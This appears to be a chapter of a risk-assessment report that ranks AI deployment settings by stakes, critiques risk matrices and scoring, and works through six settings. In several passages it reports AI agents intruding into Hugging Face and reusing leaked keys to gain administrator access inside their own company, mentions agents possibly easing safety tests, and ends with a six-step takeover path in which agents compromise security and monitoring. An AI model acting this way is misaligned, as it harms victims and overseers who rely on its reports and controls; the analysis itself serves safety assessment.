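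AI research has better records than any other setting, but the difficulty is reading them. The Hugging Face intrusion was easy to notice because a server broke down and the victim complained. If an agent quietly made a safety test easier to pass, no victim would have reason to complain, and the mistaken result could be used in deciding whether to release a model. The same setting can therefore deserve two ratings, one for intrusions and a worse one for corrupted results.

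### What secrecy does

Secrecy reduces the number of people who could notice a failure. Hugging Face published its notice within days, and the notice reached OpenAI before OpenAI had any idea that its agents were responsible. OpenAI found the matching credentials through its own investigation, so it might have made the connection anyway. But two agencies barred by their rules from comparing evidence could each have kept investigating only its own half of the incident.

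It also keeps outsiders from checking how well an organisation corrects itself. METR's review with Redwood Research covered only 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI set, so it missed the warnings of May and June, which became public because OpenAI chose to publish them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a wider assessment of four AI companies, says that each company could withdraw silently before it approved the use of its information and could have non-public details removed. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it thought neither solid nor important enough, partly to protect its relations with the companies. An assessor who relies on such reviews should expect the organisations with the worst records to be missing from them.

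Secret settings can also have advantages. Details of a weakness help attackers until it is repaired, and an armed force may have a stricter chain of command than a company, so that an order to stop takes effect at once. Neither advantage requires an organisation to hide the fact of a failure from its own leaders or from an independent inspector with clearance. The assessor of a secret setting should ask who outside the unit has the right to see its failures. If nobody does, the assessor should rate the setting as if nobody were monitoring it.

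### What lost skill does

A timely warning can be useless if people have lost the skill to do the job without the AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% a few months afterwards. The study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed, so it does not prove that the AI caused the drop. If it did, experienced specialists lost a good part of their skill within months.

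People who lose skill become worse at noticing an agent's errors, as well as at doing the work without it. A dispatcher who has not planned a switching sequence for five years may not see that the agent's sequence is dangerous. An analyst who reads only summaries cannot tell that a summary misstates a cargo list. The loss of skill is easy to overlook because everything works normally until the system stops.

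Operators can slow the loss of skill by having people do the work regularly. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that errors in manual flying had increased and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. An electricity company could similarly have its dispatchers run the network themselves for one shift a week. This costs money and may slightly worsen performance on those shifts, so companies tend to drop it.

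### Rating the chance of correction

The four answers can be turned into a rating in which, as with the other criteria, a higher rating means higher stakes:

| Rating | Prospect of correction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Failures are obvious, and staff have recently practised stopping the system and working without it | Vaccine-store agent with a tested alarm and a technician on site |
| Moderate | All four answers are yes on a working day, but not at night or when one person is away | Agent that makes a bank's payments |
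| High | One answer is usually no | Switching agent at a company whose dispatchers no longer switch by hand |
| Very high | Two or more answers are usually no | AI-drafted secret reports that few people see and nobody checks against the sources |

How long each step takes belongs to the rating for speed. This rating covers whether the step happens at all.

Operators can also use the unannounced drills that measure response times to count how many planted faults reach someone with the authority to stop the system. The faults should include subtle ones, such as a plausible wrong figure in a report, because staff will nearly always catch an obvious one. Even if all 20 planted faults reach that person, the true miss rate could be as high as 14% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If five of the 20 get no further than the on-call desk, the company knows which step to repair.

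## Combining the criteria into one ranking

Rating two settings on five criteria does not by itself rank them. If a bank's payment agent rates higher for adversarial pressure and an electricity company's switching agent rates higher for severity, the assessor has to decide which difference matters more. In the common methods, the arithmetic determines the answer, often without the assessor noticing, and each method can rank the less dangerous setting higher.

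### Adding scores

The simplest method gives each rating a number, multiplies it by a weight for the criterion's importance, and adds the results. Anyone can see the weights and argue about them. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a blog post, notes that such sums can beat intuition, provided someone checks the predictions against reality. Nobody can yet check predictions about loss of control this way, because there are too few cases.

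A sum also lets good ratings offset a bad one. If low counts as 1, moderate as 2, and very high as 4, an agent that could kill thousands of people but rates low on the other four criteria scores 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8, while an agent that rates moderate on everything scores 10. That order might be right if staff would almost always stop the deadlier agent in time, but the sum is the same whether or not they would.

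Adding scores makes more sense when each step on a scale multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. The sum in the car standard is defensible for this reason, since exposure rises about tenfold from E3 to E4, and so does the share of drivers who fail to avoid the harm from C1 to C2. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, accepts that the car scales are logarithmic but objects to their vague boundaries. One exposure level covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more, which leaves a gap between them. The choice of level in a borderline case can move a product from ASIL D to ASIL C, which Krisper says halves the development effort.

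### Multiplying scores

Suppose a deadly failure rates 10 for severity and 2 on each of two other scales, and a milder one rates 4 on all three. Multiplying the ratings gives 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 for the deadly failure and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 for the milder one, so the milder one ranks higher. But if each point stood for a factor of ten, the deadly failure would be a hundred times worse, because its ratings add up to 14 and the other's add up to 12.

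The fault lies in treating labels as quantities. A rating of 8 is worse than a rating of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), following the engineer John Bowles, describes the problems this causes for the risk priority number, which is the product of three ratings from 1 to 10. Only 120 different products are possible, so 88% of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 never occur. A severity of 3 with other ratings of 8 and 8 gives 192, as does a severity of 8 with other ratings of 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the product in the first case but only 24 in the second.

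*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of measures for general-purpose AI, also describes multiplying likelihood by severity, each usually scored from 1 to 5. On its example scales, likelihood runs from 1 for a chance below 1% to 5 for a chance above 90%, and severity runs from 1 for mild inconvenience to 5 for a death or a loss of more than $10 million. A 0.9% chance of killing someone (1 × 5) therefore gets the same score as a 95% chance of mildly inconveniencing someone (5 × 1).

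Shebl and colleagues also compared the results of two hospital teams with the hospitals' own incident reports on two antibiotics. Of 22 reported incidents, nine were of types neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were missed doses. The teams also rated failures as far more frequent and more severe than the reports indicated. Staff probably leave many incidents unreported, which would explain part of the difference in frequency. It would not explain why the teams overlooked missed doses, the most common reported failure, and no formula for combining scores can rank a failure that is missing from the list.

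### Cox's case against risk matrices

A risk matrix avoids arithmetic by using a table that gives a class for each combination of severity and frequency, but it can still rank risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats an example based on an older version of the US military standard. A leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour loses 52.5 pounds a week, and a leak of ten pounds once a week loses ten. The matrix rates the first leak "medium" and the second "high", although the first loses five times as much fuel.

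*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the best-known critique of the method, argues that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Matrices can lead to worse-than-random decisions when severe hazards tend to be rare and mild ones common.

The proof of that last claim needs only a table with four cells. Measure severity and frequency from 0 to 1, divide each scale at 0.5, and define risk as severity × frequency. The matrix calls a hazard low if it is below 0.5 on both scales and medium if it is above 0.5 on one. Now suppose that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity:

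| Severity | Frequency | True risk | Class in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |

Every hazard on this line that the matrix rates medium has a true risk below 0.125, and every hazard it rates low has a true risk of at least 0.125. So whenever the matrix puts two of these hazards in different classes, it ranks the less risky one higher, while a coin flip would rank them correctly half the time.

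A ranking by stakes leaves out frequency, but it can go wrong in the same way if its criteria tend to move in opposite directions. Knight Capital's fast, obvious failure and the benefits agent's slow, hidden one are opposite extremes. A matrix of speed against timely correction could therefore rank a failure that is extreme on one criterion above a moderate one that does more harm.

### What others have answered

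Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's claim on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as the argument requires, yet the matrix put the real infections in a sensible order. The ranking failed only when they added cases generated from a curve fitted to the data. The matrix then rated two invented hazards with risks of 0.21 and 0.50 as medium, and a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 as low. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them. The test is only mild evidence in favour of matrices, because the severity figures were judgements and there were only 12 infections. The low class also contained risks that differed a thousandfold, which confirmed another of Cox's complaints.

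Some faults come from careless design. A review published by the Society of Petroleum Engineers found that most of the papers it examined coloured their matrices inconsistently, so that some red cells carried less risk than some yellow ones. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) prevent such errors in weather warnings by using a matrix in which the warning level never falls when severity or certainty rises. They also make the severity classes overlap, so that "moderate" means moderate or worse. Without this overlap, a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain could produce no warning because each chance is below the 10% threshold, while an 11% chance of moderate rain alone would produce one.

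Taggart and Wilke also derive the cut-off points from the cost of mistakes:

probability at which to warn = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If wrongly leaving a setting out of the top class is nine times as bad as wrongly including one, an assessor should include any setting with at least a 10% chance of belonging there.

Their repairs make a matrix coherent, but it is still coarse, so two hazards in the same cell can differ enormously. Taggart and Wilke limit the method to cases where the matrix is an adequate model of risk. Others have proposed logarithmic scales, which spread the hazards out more evenly but are harder to read. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* cites a survey of ecologists in which 56% correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic scales, against 93% for ordinary ones. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* presents the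 matrix as a screening tool for deciding which issues need treatment first. That is a reasonable use, but it falls far short of producing a final ranking.

### Ranking by severity first

Another way to avoid arithmetic is to sort settings by the most important criterion and use the others only to break ties. Wheeler's *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011) proposes a code that ranks failures this way in failure mode and effects analysis, with severity as the first digit. A failure rated 10, 2 and 2 then ranks above one rated 4, 4 and 4.

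Sorting this way lets even the smallest difference in severity outweigh all the other criteria. A failure rated 10, 1 and 1 ranks above one rated 9, 9 and 9, although people would probably catch and correct the deadlier failure and miss the other. The order also depends on where the class boundaries lie. If 99 deaths fall in one class and 101 in the next, a difference of two deaths decides the ranking.

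The car industry's action priority table gives severity the most weight without letting it decide every case. Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026), in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, compared the table with the older method, which multiplies the ratings into one score. Nine physicists rated 63 ways a cancer treatment could go wrong. Seven failures were high-risk under the table, and the same seven plus 23 more were high-risk under the older method. Rangel and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both methods used the same ratings.

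They found the table less affected by disagreement among the raters, but their own counts cast doubt on this, because the choice of ratings changed the table's results more than the older method's. The table selected 8 failures using the average of the physicists' ratings, 38 using the highest ratings and 7 using a mixture that stressed severity. The older method, which the table was meant to improve, selected 24, 30 and 30 respectively.

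### Dominance

One setting dominates another if it rates at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. Comparing settings this way requires no weights or numerical scores. Renumbering the levels without changing their order doesn't affect the result, nor does counting a criterion twice, because the copy adds no new condition.

However, dominance leaves most pairs of settings unordered. If two settings had random, independent ratings on five criteria with four levels each, one would dominate the other about 19% of the time. Among ten settings, that would order only eight or nine of the 45 pairs. Real ratings should order somewhat more, because settings that are bad in one respect are often bad in others. With dominance, unlike with a matrix, the assessor can see which pairs the method can't order.

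Dominance can also give a wrong answer if the levels are too coarse. Suppose the top severity level covers everything above 100 deaths. A setting that could kill 200 people and rates slightly higher for speed would then dominate one that could kill two million. The severity scale needs at least one level for every tenfold increase in harm.

The same idea applies to a whole range of outcomes. *Rating criteria, risk measures, and risk consistency* (2025), a mathematical paper on financial ratings, sets out a condition for a sound rating. If all risk-averse investors agree that one loss is riskier than another, the riskier loss must not get the better rating. Ranking by the worst credible case can violate this condition. In the earlier bank example, one failure in 100 costs $1 billion and the rest cost $1 million. If each of the factory's failures instead costs $10 million, the bank is worse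 on average and far less predictable, so every risk-averse judge would call it riskier. But if the assessor ignores outcomes rarer than one in 50, the bank's worst credible case is $1 million and the factory ranks as higher-stakes.

### Counting the same minutes twice

Speed, noticing and correcting together determine how much harm builds up before somebody stops it. The speed rating already includes response times, so if slow technicians raise both that rating and the one for timely correction, adding the ratings counts the same delay twice.

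Keeping the two definitions apart avoids this, but a sum still misranks extreme cases. If a ship's agent launches missiles that nobody can recall, it makes no difference whether the crew notices at once or an hour later. But a sum would rank a ship with an alert crew well below one with an inattentive crew.

When the criteria are ratings, a better rule is to keep the higher of the two, because a failure runs its course if there is too little time to stop it or if nobody acts. This rule understates the risk of a setting that is moderately bad on both counts, but it needs no arithmetic on the levels. *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) similarly develops a way to combine engineers' ratings without turning them into arbitrary numbers.

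Double counting can affect other criteria too. For example, adding Stix and colleagues' scores for severity and persistence would double the weight of one dollar estimate.

### An illustrative model of expected loss

When an assessor can estimate severity, speed and correction time as numbers, a simple model can combine them without counting anything twice. The model is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data on AI failures. Suppose harm grows at a steady rate h until it reaches a cap L, the most that can be lost in that setting. Suppose also that the time until people correct the failure follows an exponential distribution with mean T, which means the chance of correction in the next minute is the same however long the failure has lasted.

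If people correct a failure after t minutes, the loss is ht or L, whichever is smaller. The chance that the loss exceeds some amount x below the cap is the chance that the failure lasts longer than x ÷ h minutes, which is exp(−x ÷ (hT)). Adding up this chance over all amounts from 0 to L gives the average loss:

expected loss = hT × (1 − exp(−L ÷ (hT)))

The rate h and the time T appear only as a product, so doubling the speed of harm does exactly as much damage as doubling the time to correction. With a T of 45 minutes and an L of $10 billion, the formula gives:

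| Rate of harm | Expected loss | With T halved | With L halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million a minute | $0.45 billion | $0.23 billion | $0.45 billion |
| $200 million a minute | $6.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $3.8 billion |
| $1 billion a minute | $9.0 billion | $8.1 billion | $4.7 billion |

At $10 million a minute, roughly the rate at which Knight Capital lost money, people nearly always stop the failure long before the loss reaches the cap, so halving the time to correction halves the loss. At $1 billion a minute, the loss reaches the cap in ten minutes, usually before anyone has acted, and halving the time to correction reduces the average loss by only a tenth. To halve the loss at that rate by speed alone, operators would have to cut their average response time from 45 minutes to about five.

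Better monitoring therefore does most to make a setting safe where harm is slow compared with the cap. But it saves the most money where harm would reach the cap in about the time people take to respond. The saving per failure is $0.23 billion at the slowest rate, $2.0 billion at the middle rate and $0.9 billion at the fastest. At the fastest rate, a smaller cap, such as a limit on the total an agent can transfer, saves almost five times as much as faster monitoring. Such a limit must apply automatically, because people would be too late to apply it.

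The model underestimates the losses from fast harm. Under its exponential distribution, people have a 20% chance of correcting the failure within the first ten minutes, but most real teams could not respond that quickly. If every response took at least ten minutes, the loss at $1 billion a minute would always be the full $10 billion, and halving the average response time would save nothing unless it also shortened that minimum.

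The model also underestimates the losses from failures that nobody notices. If one failure in 20 at the slowest rate goes unnoticed and reaches the cap, the expected loss becomes 0.05 × $10 billion + 0.95 × $0.45 billion, or about $0.93 billion, which is about twice the original figure. Halving the response time would then reduce the expected loss by only about a quarter. Operators of slow settings should check whether staff notice failures before paying for faster responses.

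Even a correct ranking doesn't show how to spend a budget. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that working down a priority list can conflict with choosing the set of measures that does the most good, when the benefits of the measures are uncertain and correlated. Overlap between measures causes a simpler version of the problem. Suppose a company can afford two of three monitoring tools, which would prevent losses of $10 million, $9 million and $6 million if each were used alone. If the first two catch mostly the same failures and together prevent only $11 million in losses, the company should buy the first and third, which together prevent $16 million.

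### Settings to exclude

The ranking should exclude some settings. A high rank means that operators need to add safeguards, and with enough of them the deployment can go ahead. Stix and colleagues rule out deploying AI in direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the safeguards.

The model makes their position easier to defend. Nobody can recall a launched missile, so monitoring doesn't reduce the harm, and the expected loss is close to the cap, which may be the lives of a large part of humanity. Only a low probability of failure could then justify the deployment, and any estimate of that probability would be a guess.

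A fixed ban can also do harm, because a tired officer might act on a false alarm that an AI system would have recognised. But a ban that covers only the launch does little harm, since AI systems can still check alarms. Governments have partly accepted this line. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

It is easy to comply with a narrow ban without removing the risk, because systems that only advise can also sway leaders, as Shanahan warns. An exclusion should therefore state which permission it forbids, and related advisory systems should be rated separately and included in the ranking.

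Too many exclusions would make the ranking pointless. A setting is a candidate for exclusion if the worst credible outcome is both permanent and enormous, nothing could stop the harm once it began, and a system with fewer permissions could provide most of the benefit. By this test, a laboratory should never let an agent release a dangerous pathogen without human approval. The switching agent stays in the ranking because people can restore power. The harm from one ship is usually limited, so a ship's missile agent also stays in the ranking, but near the top. The excluded settings belong in a separate list above the ranking, so that nobody mistakes their absence for a sign of safety.

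### A procedure

These methods fail in different ways, so an assessor learns more by checking whether they agree than by choosing one:

1. Define each setting by its use, environment, affordances and permissions. Split a setting in two if parts of it would get different ratings, and take out the exclusions.
2. Ask several people to rate each setting separately, with a lowest and a highest plausible level for each criterion.
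3. Merge speed and timely correction by keeping the higher rating, then look for dominance.
4. For the pairs that remain, add the scores under many different weights, and change the numbers that stand for the levels.
5. Report which orderings survive, and what would reverse the others.

Letting raters mark ranges may change their answers. Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz (2025), in *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, had healthcare workers assess the same scenarios with a traditional matrix and with a method that lets people mark a range on both scales. The two methods gave systematically different results, especially for probabilities. The study doesn't establish which answers were closer to the truth, but a range at least shows how unsure the rater was. Ratings of timely correction will probably need the widest ranges, because the physicists in Rangel and colleagues' study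 disagreed most about how detectable a failure was, even after discussing it.

Take three settings with invented ratings, where 1 is low and 4 is very high:

| Setting | Severity and reversibility | Speed or correction, whichever is higher | Adversarial pressure | Breadth and correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that runs a chemical plant | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent that runs a warehouse | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
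| Office assistant used in many sectors | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The chemical plant dominates the warehouse, so it ranks higher under any weights. But if the scores are ranges, and the plant's severity could be as low as 3 while the warehouse's could be as high as 4, the plant no longer dominates. The assessor should then find out more about both before ranking them.

Neither the plant nor the office assistant dominates the other. With equal weights, the plant leads by 12 points to 11, but its lead is fragile. The assistant overtakes it if breadth gets more than a third of the total weight and the other criteria share the rest equally. If each level instead stands for ten times as much as the one below (1, 10, 100 and 1,000), that threshold falls to 27%, barely more than an equal share.

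The order of the warehouse and the office assistant depends even more on the assessor's choices. If levels are scored from 1 to 4, the warehouse ranks higher when severity gets more than 40% of the weight, which many people would think reasonable. If each level scores ten times the one below, severity needs 79% of the weight. The assessor could report that the plant ranks above the warehouse, that it probably ranks above the assistant unless breadth matters most, and that the order of the warehouse and the assistant depends on a judgement about how much weight severity deserves.

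## A worked ranking of six settings

The six settings are an air defence battery, a language model that analyses intelligence, a power grid, a trading desk, an AI laboratory and a consumer assistant. None meets the test for exclusion.

Speed, adversarial pressure, breadth and timely correction already have scales from low to very high. Severity needs one too. Each level covers the worst credible outcome of one failure in one deployment, and either figure is enough to reach it:

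| Severity | Deaths | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None | Under $100 million |
| Moderate | Up to 100 | $100 million to $10 billion |
| High | 100 to 1,000 | $10 billion to $100 billion |
| Very high | Over 1,000 | Over $100 billion |

An outcome counts as credible if something like it has already happened, with or without AI, or if one further event would have caused it. This cut-off excludes far-fetched scenarios, but it tends to give higher ratings to settings with a long record of accidents, which AI laboratories do not have. If the evidence is consistent with two or more levels, the rating is unknown and the table gives the range.

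### Two military settings

The air defence battery protects an airbase against missiles and drones. Its software reads the radar, classifies what it detects, and may fire at anything it classifies as an attack unless the crew stops it.

The US Army's Patriot batteries worked much like this in Iraq in 2003. Their operating protocol was largely automatic and the crews had learned to trust the software, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. They also fired on two friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified as missiles, killing three crew members aboard. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the batteries wrongly fired at about one sortie in 20,000. But real missiles were so rare that two of the 11 targets they fired on were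 friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that the protocol was automatic because planners expected heavy missile attacks, which would leave crews too little time to decide on each shot. Class slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) list flight times of three to seven minutes for two Iraqi missile types.

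US policy still allows such systems. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the Pentagon's rules exempt some weapons from senior-level review, including those that defend bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks" under an operator's supervision. Manufacturers are also offering more automation. Terrill's *Powerus unveils fully autonomous drone interceptors* (2026) describes a product that launches as soon as it detects a threat, though a product announcement is poor evidence of how a weapon performs or who uses it.

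The worst credible outcome is shooting down an airliner. The US cruiser *Vincennes* shot one down in 1988, killing 290 people, and Iranian air defences shot down another in 2020, killing 176. People made both decisions, but software could make the same mistake. A battery that guards a city against chemical or nuclear warheads could let thousands die by failing to fire, so it would be a separate setting with a higher severity rating.

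A newer incident, from March 2026, can't support a rating for automated batteries because its cause is disputed. According to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American fighters, whose six crew members all survived. But Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, relays a claim by Iranian pilots that a Kuwaiti fighter jet shot down the aircraft.

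The language model in the other military setting reads classified reports and writes summaries and lists of possible targets for commanders. It has no permission to fire a weapon or issue an order.

During the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude inside Maven, a targeting platform made by Palantir. Accounts of Claude's role differ. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the command used it through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* says that Claude did not recommend targets directly but connected Maven's other components and made them easier to use. The second account explains the mechanism in more detail and is probably closer to the truth. The difference has little effect on the stakes, because in both accounts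 commanders act on what the platform produces.

The missile that hit the Iranian school killed 175 people, according to Defense One. The building had once belonged to the military base next door but was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One concludes that the targeting process moved faster than people could verify the data. No published account shows that a language model caused the error, and analysts made such mistakes before they had AI. Still, one false entry in this setting can do that much harm. The near-miss over the Chinese ship could have been worse, since a boarding could have led to fighting between two nuclear powers. Severity is therefore high or very high.

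Kane and Chaudhry report that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. More suppliers could make it less likely that every unit receives the same wrong answer. But units that all work through Maven still share its data and faults, so breadth and correlation stay high.

### A power grid and a trading desk

The grid agent balances supply and demand and switches lines for a region of about 25 million people, without a dispatcher approving each command. AI does not yet have full authority over switching, though that is a plausible next step, so the evidence on severity and speed has to come from blackouts that did not involve AI.

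In February 2021 a winter storm cut power to millions of homes in Texas, and the state counted 246 deaths. The grid operator said afterwards that the network had come within five minutes of a total collapse that could have lasted for weeks. A collapse like that counts as credible under the cut-off, and it would probably have killed well over 1,000 people, so severity is very high.

In April 2025 a cascade of failures blacked out Spain and Portugal in about half a minute. No dispatcher can respond that quickly, but automatic devices can disconnect part of a network and save the rest, so this setting rates high on speed. It rates moderate on timely correction as long as the company's dispatchers still practise switching by hand.

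The trading agent buys and sells shares with a bank's own money, up to a fixed limit and without approval for each order. The severity is moderate, judging by Knight Capital's loss of $460 million. Harm builds up within minutes, but staff can see the positions, and stopping the agent hurts nobody.

Opponents can profit from a trading agent by deceiving it. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. US share prices fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes. Many people blamed trading programs that read the news. An attacker could have profited by betting on a fall before posting the report, so adversarial pressure is high. The case also suggests that many programs can react to the same false input together. But firms seldom publish which models they trade with, so breadth and correlation are unknown.

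### A laboratory and a consumer assistant

The research agents write code, run experiments and test new models for a leading AI company. They can use its computing clusters and run code without approval, and some can reach the internet, whether or not this was intended.

The Hugging Face incident shows how far a failure in this setting can spread. Only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents on OpenAI's test took part, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). After Hugging Face locked those agents out, agents in a separate test found keys that the first group had left in a shared store and used them to gain administrator access inside OpenAI, according to the timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

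Severity is the hardest rating in this exercise. The intrusion did little lasting damage. If the agents had also altered the models and datasets that other companies download from Hugging Face, the result might have resembled NotPetya, a 2017 attack that spread through Ukrainian accounting software and cost about $10 billion worldwide. Damage on that scale would be rated moderate. Some researchers think a failure in a laboratory could end with AI systems seizing power, which would be beyond the top of the scale. The rating is therefore unknown.

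The consumer assistant answers questions, reads its user's email and buys things with a stored card. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, though no single model serves all of them. A failure that affects one user does little harm. A high rating for breadth and correlation is fairer than the moderate one normally given when harm only adds up across users. If a faulty update led one user in a million into a fatal mistake, 700 people would die among 700 million users.

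### The ratings

| Setting | Severity and reversibility | Speed | Adversarial pressure | Breadth and correlation | Timely correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence | High: could destroy an airliner | Very high: nobody can recall an interceptor | Very high: the enemy wants it to fail | High: neighbouring batteries run the same software | High: the crew may not be able to stop safely under attack |
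| Military analysis | Unknown, high or very high: a wrong strike or a clash between states | Moderate: most operations take hours to prepare | Very high: the enemy can plant false data | High: many units rely on one platform | Very high: a false report looks genuine and few people may read it |
| Power grid | Very high: a collapse could last weeks | High: only automatic devices act in time | Very high: hostile states prepare for years | High: neighbours with the same agent could not help | Moderate: blackouts are obvious and dispatchers can take over |
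| Trading | Moderate: hundreds of millions of dollars | High: only an automatic stop is fast enough | High: attackers can pick the moment | Unknown, moderate or high: firms seldom name their models | Low: positions are visible and staff can halt trading |
| AI laboratory | Unknown, moderate to very high: from an intrusion to a takeover | Moderate: the attack took days | High: spies want the models and would hide | Very high: a corrupted model could reach every sector | Very high: nobody can read all the logs, and warnings stalled |
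| Consumer assistant | Low: one user's money or data | Low: the total builds up over days | Moderate: thieves take what they can and move on | High: hundreds of millions of users | Unknown, moderate or high: users may miss a subtle fault |

### What dominance settles

The procedure first combines the ratings for speed and timely correction by keeping the higher one. Air defence, military analysis, the power grid and the laboratory then each dominate both trading and the consumer assistant, whatever the unknown ratings are. This ranks eight of the 15 pairs without weighting the criteria.

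Military analysis also rates at least as high as air defence on every merged criterion, and it dominates air defence if its severity is very high. Analysis software could rank above a battery that fires by itself, even though the software has no permission to fire, because a false report can mislead people for months, while a battery's crew usually finds out what the battery has hit.

The other six pairs stay open. Five are among the top four settings, and the sixth is trading against the consumer assistant.

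### Two sets of weights

Many people who worry about weapons care most about failures that kill quickly. One set of weights reflects this by giving severity and speed 35% each and the other three criteria 10% each. The other set is for people who worry more about failures that spread unseen. It gives breadth and timely correction 35% each and the rest 10% each. Both sets keep speed and timely correction apart, because this is where the two groups disagree, although some delays then count twice. With low as 1 and very high as 4, the weighted averages are:

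| Setting | Equal weights | Speed and lethal harm | Correlation and detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence | 3.40 | 3.45 | 3.20 |
| Military analysis | 3.20–3.40 | 2.85–3.20 | 3.35–3.45 |
| Power grid | 3.20 | 3.35 | 2.85 |
| AI laboratory | 3.00–3.40 | 2.50–3.20 | 3.50–3.70 |
| Trading | 2.20–2.40 | 2.35–2.45 | 1.85–2.20 |
| Consumer assistant | 1.80–2.00 | 1.40–1.50 | 2.15–2.50 |

The laboratory replaces air defence in first place. Air defence's lead is fragile, because the power grid overtakes it if severity gets more than 41% of the weight and the other criteria keep their proportions. If each level stands for ten times as much as the one below, military analysis and the laboratory tie for first place under the same weights, provided both have very high severity.

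The laboratory still ranks first under the other weights after that change of scoring. It also ranks first if its severity is only moderate, which is a reason to distrust its lead. In that case a failure on the scale of NotPetya ranks above one that could start a war, because the sum lets poor detection make up for smaller harm. Raising severity's weight from 10% to 13% is enough to put military analysis first when its severity is very high.

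### Steckler: military systems are the present danger

*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) gives a reason to rank the military settings high. Jake Steckler, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI and a former US Army aviation officer, writes that poorly controlled AI, especially in military use, poses "clear, present, and large-scale threats" even without a takeover. He takes escapes by AI agents seriously but doubts that they will lead to AI systems overthrowing governments by force.

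To do that, AI systems would have to seize existing weapons, build their own, or persuade armed forces to stand down. Steckler argues that the first route is much harder than people outside the military assume, because most American weapons are physically guarded, operated by people and disconnected from the internet. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment as a company commander, and thinks a swarm of agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with control of the internet and the power grid. Armed forces also change slowly, and the US nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

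Steckler's position fits a ranking that gives more weight to speed and lethal harm and is strict about which outcomes are credible. Its best support is that the harm has already happened, as in the strike on the school, whereas nobody has yet died in an AI takeover. Steckler also expects many safeguards against present military failures to help against a takeover, and thinks officials will accept the case for them more readily.

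The strongest objection comes from Steckler's own evidence. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) finds that American systems mostly help people process data and that drones still need a lot of attention from pilots. If armed forces adopt AI this slowly, weapons that choose their targets with advanced AI are not yet a large danger either. The air defence rating rests mainly on Patriot, whose automation predates the current kind of AI. The military danger that has grown in 2026 is in analysis, and the analysis model ranks high mainly because its errors are hard to notice. Someone who shares Steckler's concern should therefore give more weight to detection, which also moves the laboratory up the ranking.

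### Cotra: the laboratory comes before everything else

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident for METR and Redwood Research, drew a very different conclusion from it. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes the incident as feeling "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by way of the AI company itself. Cotra expects leading agents to be capable, within about six months of the August essay, of setting up a lasting hidden deployment inside a company. The essay then traces how that could end in a takeover:

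1. The agents bring newer and more capable models into their group.
2. They compromise the company's security and monitoring.
3. The company hands more and more of its work to agents.
4. The group comes to control the company's operations and the development of its future models.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on these systems.
6. The agents use that dependence to seize power.

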